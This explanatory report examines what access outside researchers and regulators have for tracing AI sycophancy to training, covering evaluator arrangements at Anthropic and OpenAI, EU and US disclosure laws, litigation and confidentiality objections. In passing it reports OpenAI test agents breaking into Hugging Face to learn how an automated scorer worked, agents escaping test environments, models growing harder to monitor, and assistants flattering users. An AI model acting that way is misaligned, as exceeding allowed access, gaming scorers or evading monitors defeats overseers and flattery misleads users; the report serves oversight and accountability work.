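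They also consider the length of access, which ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Post-training OLMo 3 took about nine days, so an evaluator with a week could do little retraining, even using the developer's computers.

This scale is for finding dangerous capabilities, and a higher level isn't always more useful for tracing behavior to training. An evaluator who could only send prompts, but could send them to every checkpoint, would learn more about when flattery appeared than one with full access to only the released model. Information about the model may matter more than access to its internals, since it can include details of the training data and deployment settings.

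*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits on four levels by how much confidence they justify. At AAL-1, the lowest level and the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. Relying on the company's word is a problem for tracing behavior to training because an auditor who takes the developer's list of rewards on trust can't know whether it is complete.

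Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, governance records, staff and training processes. Access to training processes could reasonably include checkpoints and reward models. The audits would cover unintended behavior and social harms, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. Auditors could therefore check whether a reward for user approval made an assistant sycophantic.

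### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models and datasets. OpenAI let three researchers investigate. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

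The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but worked there for six, over three visits, and answered seven agreed questions. OpenAI invited them back, the last time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. Their main evidence was the agents' messages to each other and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

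OpenAI agreed from the start that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, and it limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The researchers reported that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

They concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, not to steal the test answers. This finding describes what the agents were trying to do but doesn't identify the training that made them willing to do it, and the investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training. OpenAI described the main model as an internal prototype it had never intended to release, so other researchers can't run their own tests on it through the public API.

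OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This is useful evidence about the product around the model, but it doesn't show which training signal was responsible for the tendency.

METR had proposed a much broader investigation in July. The Decoder reported that investigators would examine whether specific reinforcement-learning runs had reinforced the misbehavior, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's remedy would address the cause. They would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would also need to search the training data with classifiers and run ablations, which remove one part of the training to see whether the behavior changes.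 METR thought this could take weeks or months. Investigating GPT-4o's flattery would require nearly the same access, plus the reward models and users' clicks.

### Who decides what evaluators can publish?

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". On September 29, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Under one of its four safety measures, companies are to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord has no rules for how these outside reviews should work.

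Two people told Reuters that, as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports because they worried about leaks of trade secrets. One of the two people said that Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed by October 8. The measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time.

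Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

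A developer that gives up the right to approve a report can still control much of its content through redaction. This is a particular problem for attribution because the finding itself may be confidential. Suppose evaluators found that an assistant had become sycophantic because the developer gave too much weight to a reward based on thumbs ratings. The developer could consider both the reward's design and its weight confidential. The redacted report might then reveal only that training contributed to the behavior, which OpenAI has already said about GPT-4o.

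More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. METR's investigators acknowledged that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report on the Hugging Face attack. They stood by their conclusions.

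### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". This was a large change from 2025, when METR used internal documents, written answers and staff interviews to review an Anthropic report on sabotage.

Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, Reuters reported. It also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

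Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluator:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may publicly challenge |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier as of October. It can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute the redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more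 access after that review.

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is to test models, their safeguards and their alignment. In October, Anthropic said all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

Faculty is also less financially independent than METR. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that METR takes no money from Anthropic, whereas Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, even though it thinks pooled or government funding would be better in the long term. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. In their open letter, the evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

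Anthropic has let METR publish serious criticism. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. This is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't use its control over access to suppress every unwelcome conclusion.

But readers may not be able to check the conclusions METR publishes. On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information,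 not just the narrow categories it described in October.

METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, as evidence about training often does. Outsiders can find the gaps in OpenAI's goblin investigation only because the company published what it had compared.

### Does the access include rewards, checkpoints and feedback?

Anthropic's public descriptions are too general to establish exactly what access it has granted. The company wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can "watch models take shape in training" and follow its decisions about how to build them. It also acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what information they should see. In October, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR's access should extend to training and safeguards.

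Checkpoints are the most likely of the three to be included, since it would be hard to follow a model's development without them. But an evaluator might see only test results from each checkpoint. If the developer had already run a suitable test for sycophancy, the evaluator could use those results to find when the score rose. To run a new test, the evaluator would need to send prompts to the old checkpoints.

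METR's access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, so its access to reward models depends on what those teams can use. A team that studies sabotage may never need to check how a reward model scores praise. Even if METR can read about the rewards in internal documents, it may not be able to submit its own pairs of answers to a reward model.

Access to feedback data is the most doubtful. Reuters reported that customer data remains off limits, along with legally privileged information and model architecture. A thumbs-up click and the conversation it belongs to come from a customer, so Anthropic could reasonably treat both as customer data. UA.News instead describes these three categories as information that Anthropic can remove from METR's publications. If UA.News is right, METR might be able to study the clicks internally and publish only totals. Boero adds that Anthropic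 shares architecture details case by case, so at least that limit seems flexible.

Without the raw clicks, evaluators could still test the reward model trained on them. They would have more trouble finding out why users clicked, for instance whether they approved of flattery itself or of the longer, warmer answers that tended to contain it.

### OpenAI's plans and the October dismissals

OpenAI promised embedded assessors in September but was slower to announce any. In October, it wrote that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with safety assessors and would give details in the coming weeks, according to CNBC. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reported that OpenAI still hadn't presented its plan as of October 19. But the company continued to admit outsiders for specific projects. On October 22, METR announced that one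 of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with independent safety organizations.

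Both explanations could be partly true, since employees could break a confidentiality policy by giving information to evaluators. Neither side has published anything that shows what the employees shared or whether they had permission. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make other employees less willing to talk, which would seriously hurt efforts to trace an assistant's behavior to its cause. Records show what a developer did, but an outsider may need an employee to explain that a reward existed or which of several datasets a training run used. METR's request for private interviews matters for the same reason.

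### What can a university group studying sycophancy obtain?

These arrangements concentrate on severe risks. METR's updates from October 2025 to early November 2026 deal mainly with subjects such as sabotage, automated research and agent monitoring, and none of their titles or summaries mentions sycophancy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, assessed the risk of rogue AI agents inside those companies. METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 assessed the model's ability to speed up AI research but not its alignment.

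METR could decide to investigate sycophancy at Anthropic, since it can publish on the company's "risks, incidents and practices", in Reuters' words. But METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and many urgent requests, so a university group can't assume that METR will take up its question. The group is also unlikely to get the same access itself, because the developers choose their evaluators.

The group can use Petri, a public auditing tool developed by Anthropic, in which one AI model tests another and a third scores the transcripts for sycophancy and other behaviors. Anthropic donated Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026, according to Clauday's *Anthropic Hands Petri to Meridian Labs*. An add-on can test a model with its real production system prompt. The group could run that test with Codex, but only partly with the Claude apps, whose published prompts are incomplete. Petri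 would make measuring sycophancy faster and more realistic, but it wouldn't show which training signal caused it.

Public information about training data is much less detailed. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's list of data sources for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which includes data from users who opted in to training. The report credits Anthropic with disclosing how it acquired its data. The list shows that some user data entered training, but not how much, at what stage, or whether a thumbs-up click ever affected a reward.

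If the group asked Anthropic for more access, the request would naturally belong in the first tier. A paired test of one reward model is a narrow investigation. It could use a few hundred prompts, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues did with the preference model behind Claude 2, and it wouldn't require the weights or any customer's conversations. Anthropic hasn't said it would accept such a request, but the test would require far less from the company than providing six desks and employee-level access.

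First-tier evaluators need the developer's approval to publish, so the published reports can give a wrong overall picture even if each one is accurate. Suppose ten groups each test a reward model and five find that it favors flattery. If the developer approves all five reassuring reports but only one of the others, the public sees six reports, of which five find no problem. A developer could avoid this by agreeing before the test that the group may publish any result, with redactions limited to the prompts or settings the developer needs to protect.

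Without such an agreement, a university group can do more reliable work on open models, where it can choose the question, run the checkpoints and publish everything. It still could not test a reward learned from ChatGPT's or Claude's users.

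## What does the law oblige developers to disclose?

By late 2026, laws in Europe and the United States required developers to disclose some information about how they train their models. Most of these laws give the public a general description and reserve the details for regulators, who must keep them confidential. The main exception is the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which can give independent researchers access to a company's data and let them publish what they find.

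### Europe's public summary of training data

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, to publish a summary of the content used to train it. This requirement applies to open models too. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for the summary. The EU postponed other parts of the AI Act in July 2026, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the summary among the duties already in force.

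The summary has to cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. It can leave out material that a model receives only while answering, such as system prompts and memory.

The form has two yes-or-no questions about user data, one on whether the developer trained the model on users' interactions with it and one on whether it used data from its other products. A developer that answers yes must describe the products in general terms and tick a box for text, images, audio or video.

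Suppose one developer trained a reward model on 2 million thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and another used a few thousand conversations as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Both could answer yes on the form, name their chatbot and tick "text", so a reader couldn't tell which one had trained its assistant on user approval. Clicks may not even count as user data, because the form's examples are inputs and prompts, although the section covers interactions generally.

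The questions about synthetic data are more useful. They cover training on another model's outputs, including AI feedback in reinforcement learning. The developer must name any general-purpose model on the market that it used to generate the data. It must also provide some information about any other models it used for this, including its own unreleased ones, and that may include a general description of their training data.

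A developer that used OLMo 3's preference data would have to list Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B among the models it used. That would give researchers a reason to test both models for capitulation. But the developer wouldn't have to disclose which one wrote the preferred answers, and the effect depended heavily on that. Similarly, a summary for GPT-5.5 might show that OpenAI had trained it on an older model's answers, but not that the older model had learned from a reward to mention goblins.

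Developers briefly describe human labels and human feedback under "other sources" on the form. They don't have to include the instructions given to labelers.

It also doesn't require the exact mix of data. For each type of content, the developer chooses one of three size ranges for all its sources combined. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words), a 10,000-fold difference. The European Commission deliberately left out "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models", which it regards as commercially sensitive.

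A change in the weight of an existing reward therefore wouldn't appear in the summary. Two versions of a model can share a summary if its contents would be the same for both. If OpenAI had trained GG and HH on the same data and changed only the reward weights, one document could have covered both.

Timing is another problem. A developer that trains a released model on more data must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a materially significant difference. OpenAI withdrew HH within days, long before a routine six-month update would have been due. GPT-4o came out before the rules applied in August 2025, so OpenAI has until August 2, 2027, to publish a summary for it, and can leave gaps if it justifies them.

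### What the regulator can demand

The AI Act also requires developers to prepare technical documentation, which covers much more of what researchers need to trace a behavior to its training. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the training techniques, the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the data came from, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". For the most capable models, it must also describe alignment and fine-tuning where applicable. Complete documentation would probably have to mention any reward based on user approval, although the annex doesn't specifically require reward weights.

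Outside researchers don't receive this documentation. According to the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, developers must give some items to companies that build products on the model, but give the items meant for regulators only when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, requests them.

Article 91 of the AI Act also lets the Commission, through the AI Office, request any information beyond the standard documentation that it needs to assess whether a developer is complying with the act. It could use this power to obtain a list of rewards and their weights, but it would have to state a legal purpose for the request, and wanting to know why an assistant flatters people wouldn't be enough.

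If the answers are insufficient to assess compliance, or if the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this, and in July 2026 it set out what access they can have in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. They can be given access to model weights, source code and the systems that run the model, and may be allowed to inspect and modify the model's state while using it. Their access can extend to every level that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

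Access under Article 92 is stronger than the voluntary arrangements in an important way, because the developer doesn't choose the question or the evaluator. But the regulation doesn't specifically mention reward models, earlier checkpoints or training data. Article 92 covers access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a developer might argue that a reward model is a different model. The Commission could reply that its list of access methods isn't exhaustive and that the access has to be sufficient for the evaluation. It could also use Article 91 to request training records.

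A bigger obstacle may be showing that sycophancy is a systemic risk. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models have to assess. An assistant that reinforces false beliefs in millions of users might qualify, but a mild tendency to praise business ideas probably wouldn't.

The experts also have to keep business secrets confidential, so they could establish that a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused an assistant's flattery and still be unable to publish the evidence. When choosing experts, the Commission has to consider whether they had contracts with any developer during at least the previous 12 months. This would weigh against Accenture, which Anthropic pays for evaluation, and may make it harder to appoint other embedded evaluators.

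### How the EU has used its powers so far

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said they covered the use of external experts to test models and the monitoring of models after release. Those questions could be relevant to sycophancy, since a developer that monitors its assistant should notice if the assistant starts to flatter people. The companies replied, but their answers aren't public.

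On November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. Virkkunen acknowledged that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). None of the published accounts of these requests mentions rewards for user approval.

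Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers argued that the EU should build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. The AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, which might help if an employee knows of a reward that the developer left out of its answers.

### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

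The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Developers that sign the code have to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time.

The code doesn't specify exactly what access is appropriate. Access could follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or a more innovative approach. Charnock and colleagues think these correspond to their access levels AL1 to AL3. AL1, the lowest, includes only minimal information about the model. On that reading, a developer could satisfy the code for some releases without showing an evaluator anything about training.

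These evaluations concern systemic risks, and the code doesn't give university groups a right to conduct them. An evaluator might still be able to publish an attribution if its agreement with the developer allows it.

### Researcher access to ChatGPT

The DSA regulates very large online platforms and search engines. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because people can use it to search the web. OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, above the threshold of 45 million. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), OpenAI had until the end of December to comply.

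The designation matters because Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to obtain data. The first covers data that is already publicly accessible, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. This route may not help much with an assistant whose conversations are mostly private. The second lets a national regulator approve researchers and require the company to give them data it holds.

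Article 40 requires researchers to belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and commit to making their results publicly available free of charge. No other law discussed here gives outside researchers such a clear route from a company's internal data to a published result.

The data researchers can request could include some of what they need. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists records of how users interact with a service, results of A/B tests and changelogs as examples. The company must also provide documentation that explains the data. It can object on commercial grounds, but such objections should normally change how researchers get access rather than prevent it.

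Researchers might, for instance, apply for the data from OpenAI's A/B test of HH. They could ask to score the conversations in a secure computing environment so that no private messages leave it. OpenAI couldn't restrict their choice of analysis software unless the regulator had made that restriction a condition of access. If the test records still exist, the researchers could measure how much more HH flattered its users than the previous version did, and publish the result.

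To attribute the increase to the thumbs reward, researchers would also need the reward models, checkpoints or results from retraining. The regulation's list of examples doesn't include these, although it isn't exhaustive. Reward scores might count as data about testing new features, but a company would probably contest a request for them.

It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service". In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that most people use the chat function, which doesn't necessarily search the web. They think the chat function could arguably count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but they consider the question open. If the regulator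 rejects that argument, researchers might get data about flattery in search answers but none about ordinary conversations.

Any request also has to concern a systemic risk in the EU. A request about sycophancy seems able to meet this requirement, since the DSA covers risks to public health and mental well-being. Applicants then have to specify what data they need, and why, before they have seen it. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* calls this the "data standoff". Companies have to publish catalogues of their data, which should help, but these may be incomplete.

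The duties apply to ChatGPT from January 2027, so researchers have not yet tested them on OpenAI. In a related case, AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is using vetted access to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites, Vermeulen and Lemoine report.

### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems to publish documentation about their training data, including where the datasets came from, how they serve the system's purpose, roughly how many data points they contain, whether they include personal information, and whether the developers used synthetic data.

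The law covers post-training, because its definition of training includes fine-tuning. It also requires documentation when a developer releases a substantial modification, which can include a retrained or fine-tuned model. An update like HH might need new documentation before its release, whereas the EU's rules could give the developer six months to provide it.

The documentation can still be very general. The law calls for a "high-level summary" and allows broad ranges for the amount of data. It doesn't require developers to identify the model that wrote each side of a preference pair, or to state how much a reward counted in training. Anthropic's published list of data sources for Claude Opus 4 is similarly general.

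AB 2013 may also require less disclosure about synthetic data than the European form does. A developer must disclose that it generated synthetic data, but the law does not expressly require it to name the models it used. A developer could therefore comply while withholding the information that would have helped researchers most with OLMo 3. xAI has challenged the law in court.

### Safety reports and auditors

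Other American laws focus on severe risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report on it. The report summarizes catastrophic-risk assessments and describes how much outside evaluators took part. Developers can redact trade secrets. These requirements don't oblige developers to publish checkpoints, reward-model scores or conversation logs.

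SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the definition is narrow. Goyal and colleagues explain that it focuses on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents didn't trigger the reporting requirement.

Sycophancy is even less likely to qualify. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Flattery would more often do harm gradually, across separate conversations. A developer could discover that its assistant had encouraged thousands of people's false beliefs and have no duty under SB 53 to report it. Even if it did file a report, the state would learn about the incident but not necessarily about the training signal behind it.

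New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. Faster reports could help the state respond to an emergency, but they don't give researchers the materials they need to explain ordinary sycophancy.

In 2025, California bill AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organizations to certify AI models. Such rules could make audits more trustworthy, but registration or designation wouldn't be enough to trace an AI assistant's behavior to its training unless the auditor also had a right to examine training records. Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier developers, but developers wouldn't have to comply unless it was enacted.

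### Evidence obtained through the courts

Courts can compel developers to hand over materials that no disclosure law covers. For example, in the copyright litigation that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to produce a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying information removed. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

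The conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024 and average about 27,000 a day. That would be enough to study quite rare habits. But the sample ends five months before the April 2025 update, so it can't show how that update changed ChatGPT.

The publishers wanted the conversations to look for copies of their articles. Their lawyers and experts can examine the conversations only under a protective order, so an expert who noticed a pattern of flattery in them wouldn't be free to publish a study of it. The public can read the judges' decisions and the parties' arguments about privacy, but not the conversations.

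Lawsuits over harm to users are more likely to uncover the cause of sycophancy. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and quoted some of his conversations with ChatGPT in their complaint. OpenAI later responded publicly to the allegations but filed the full transcripts under seal. The public therefore saw only excerpts chosen by the two sides, which can't show how ChatGPT behaved over the whole period.

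Plaintiffs can investigate the effects of training through discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains evidence from the other. They can request training records and internal messages, and they can question employees under oath. OpenAI might have to disclose how it weighted the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or let the plaintiffs' expert test a model checkpoint, if a judge considered the request relevant and proportionate.

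This could provide better evidence than any public summary, but judges often let companies keep commercially sensitive material confidential. The evidence may become public if the parties rely on it at trial, but a settlement can end the case before then. In January 2026, Character.AI, another chatbot company, agreed to settle suits by several families.

State attorneys general have similar powers. In June 2026, 42 of them subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy, which could include internal tests and decisions about training. The subpoena doesn't make those records public, but eight states filed a public complaint in October. If that case goes to trial, outsiders may be able to use the states' evidence to check the claim that training made ChatGPT agreeable.

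The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate without suing. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from user engagement and how they test for harm. The FTC can publish what it learns but has to protect trade secrets, so it might report that companies train on user reactions without publishing the rewards used in that training.

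In the table, "post-training" means the stages after pretraining, including any reward for user approval.

| Law or process | Materials it can reach | Who can see them | Does it cover post-training? | Can independent scientists publish an attribution from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act training summary | General description of training data | The public | Yes | They can publish, but the details are usually too limited to establish a cause |
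| AI Act documentation and information requests | Descriptions of data and training methods, and potentially further training records | The AI Office | Yes | No, unless the information becomes public |
| AI Act model evaluations | Model weights and internal systems; access to reward models and earlier checkpoints is uncertain | The Commission and its appointed experts | Potentially | No, experts have to protect confidential information |
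| EU Code of Practice | "Appropriate" access to the model and information about it | External evaluators | Not necessarily | Only if the evaluator's agreement allows it |
| DSA vetted access | Interaction data, A/B test results and changelogs | Approved researchers | Mostly through its effects on users | Yes, but they may lack the materials to identify a training signal |
| California's AB 2013 | General description of training data | The public | Yes, including fine-tuning | They can publish, but the details are usually too limited to establish a cause |
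| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Safety reports and incident reports, but none of the five materials directly | The public for published safety information; state officials for incident reports | No specific duty to disclose post-training data or rewards | The reports don't provide enough evidence |
| Order in the copyright litigation | 20 million ChatGPT conversations | The parties' lawyers and experts | No | No, the protective order keeps the conversations confidential |
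| Suits over harm, state investigations and FTC inquiries | Potentially all five materials | Parties, their experts or government investigators | Potentially | Only from evidence that courts or agencies make public |

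## Do the confidentiality objections hold, and what would meet them?

Developers have good reasons to keep some training materials confidential, but those reasons are much stronger against publishing the materials or handing over copies than against structured access, in which researchers use sensitive materials under controls. For example, researchers can send the developer set questions and receive only the answers.

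### Trade secrets and the xAI case

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), part of its challenge to California's AB 2013, sets out the trade-secret objection in detail. xAI argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so developers spend heavily to find sources that their rivals lack. If xAI revealed its sources, it argues, competitors "would immediately move to acquire the sources they are missing". It makes the same argument about the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. It also argues that consumers mostly care how well a model performs, so the law would mainly help rivals.

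The objection is probably even stronger for rewards. A rival who learns a dataset's name still has to obtain the data, but reward weights are a few numbers that anyone could copy, and the developer may have needed many expensive training runs to find them.

xAI sued in December 2025. It claimed that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids, and compels it to speak, which violates the First. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026.

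The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets. But a company has to identify its secrets specifically enough to separate them from general knowledge in its field, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains. xAI hadn't alleged that its datasets were unique, that they were much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

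The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), the judge reasoned that the summaries help people choose between products, so he treated them as commercial speech, which gets less protection. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but an injunction requires that success be likely. He also left open whether evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers.

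The summaries California requires are usually too general to show what caused a model's behavior, and xAI could cite this as evidence that the law achieves little. If the state required more detail, the summaries would be more useful, but the trade-secret claim would be stronger.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. At the hearing on November 18, the judges appeared skeptical of its case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court hadn't published a decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, noted.

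The same court's November 9 climate decision suggests which disclosure requirements it might allow. Holland & Knight's *Proceed With Caution* (2026) explains that the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because these are facts about the business. The court found that two broader requirements, including one on climate-related financial risk, were probably unconstitutional because they compelled speech on politically fraught subjects. By that reasoning, a law requiring a developer to state how much of its assistant's reward comes from thumbs-up clicks looks fairly safe, and safer than one requiring it to discuss whether the assistant is politically biased.

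None of this settles whether a developer could keep its reward design secret. AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose reward weights, and a developer could describe a particular reward much more specifically than xAI described its data. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that a taking depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. AB 2013 applies to models released since 2022, before the law existed, which helps xAI. A developer would have a weaker claim against a law that covered only rewards designed after the law passed.

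xAI's own precautions are the best reply to the trade-secret objection, at least where researchers want access and not publication. Its employees sign confidentiality agreements, and they can use only the datasets they need, for as long as a project needs them. xAI argues that these controls keep the information secret even though its staff work with it every day. The same controls could cover an outside researcher. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under similar terms.

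### Users' privacy

The secrets in conversation logs belong mostly to users. People tell assistants about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and removing names may not hide who wrote a message that mentions the writer's job, town and children. Most users never agreed to let a university read their messages. This is a strong reason not to hand over the text.

A researcher who wants to know whether one version of an assistant flattered people more than another needs only two percentages. The researcher could write instructions for classifying the assistant's answers, and the developer could run them on its own computers and return the percentages. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations already worked much like this.

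Totals can still reveal something about individuals. If a developer reports 5,000 flattering answers for all users and 4,999 for everyone except one person, the difference shows that this person received one. *Differential privacy* prevents this by adding random noise to each total. It guarantees that including or excluding any one user changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε protects users better but requires more noise.

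Suppose a developer samples 100,000 answers from each of two versions, and 5,000 answers from the first and 6,000 from the second flatter the user. No user contributed more than 10 answers to either total. If ε is 0.1 for each total, the factor is about 1.1, and the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 141. The noise in the difference between the totals has a standard deviation of 200, so the gap of 1,000 is still clear.

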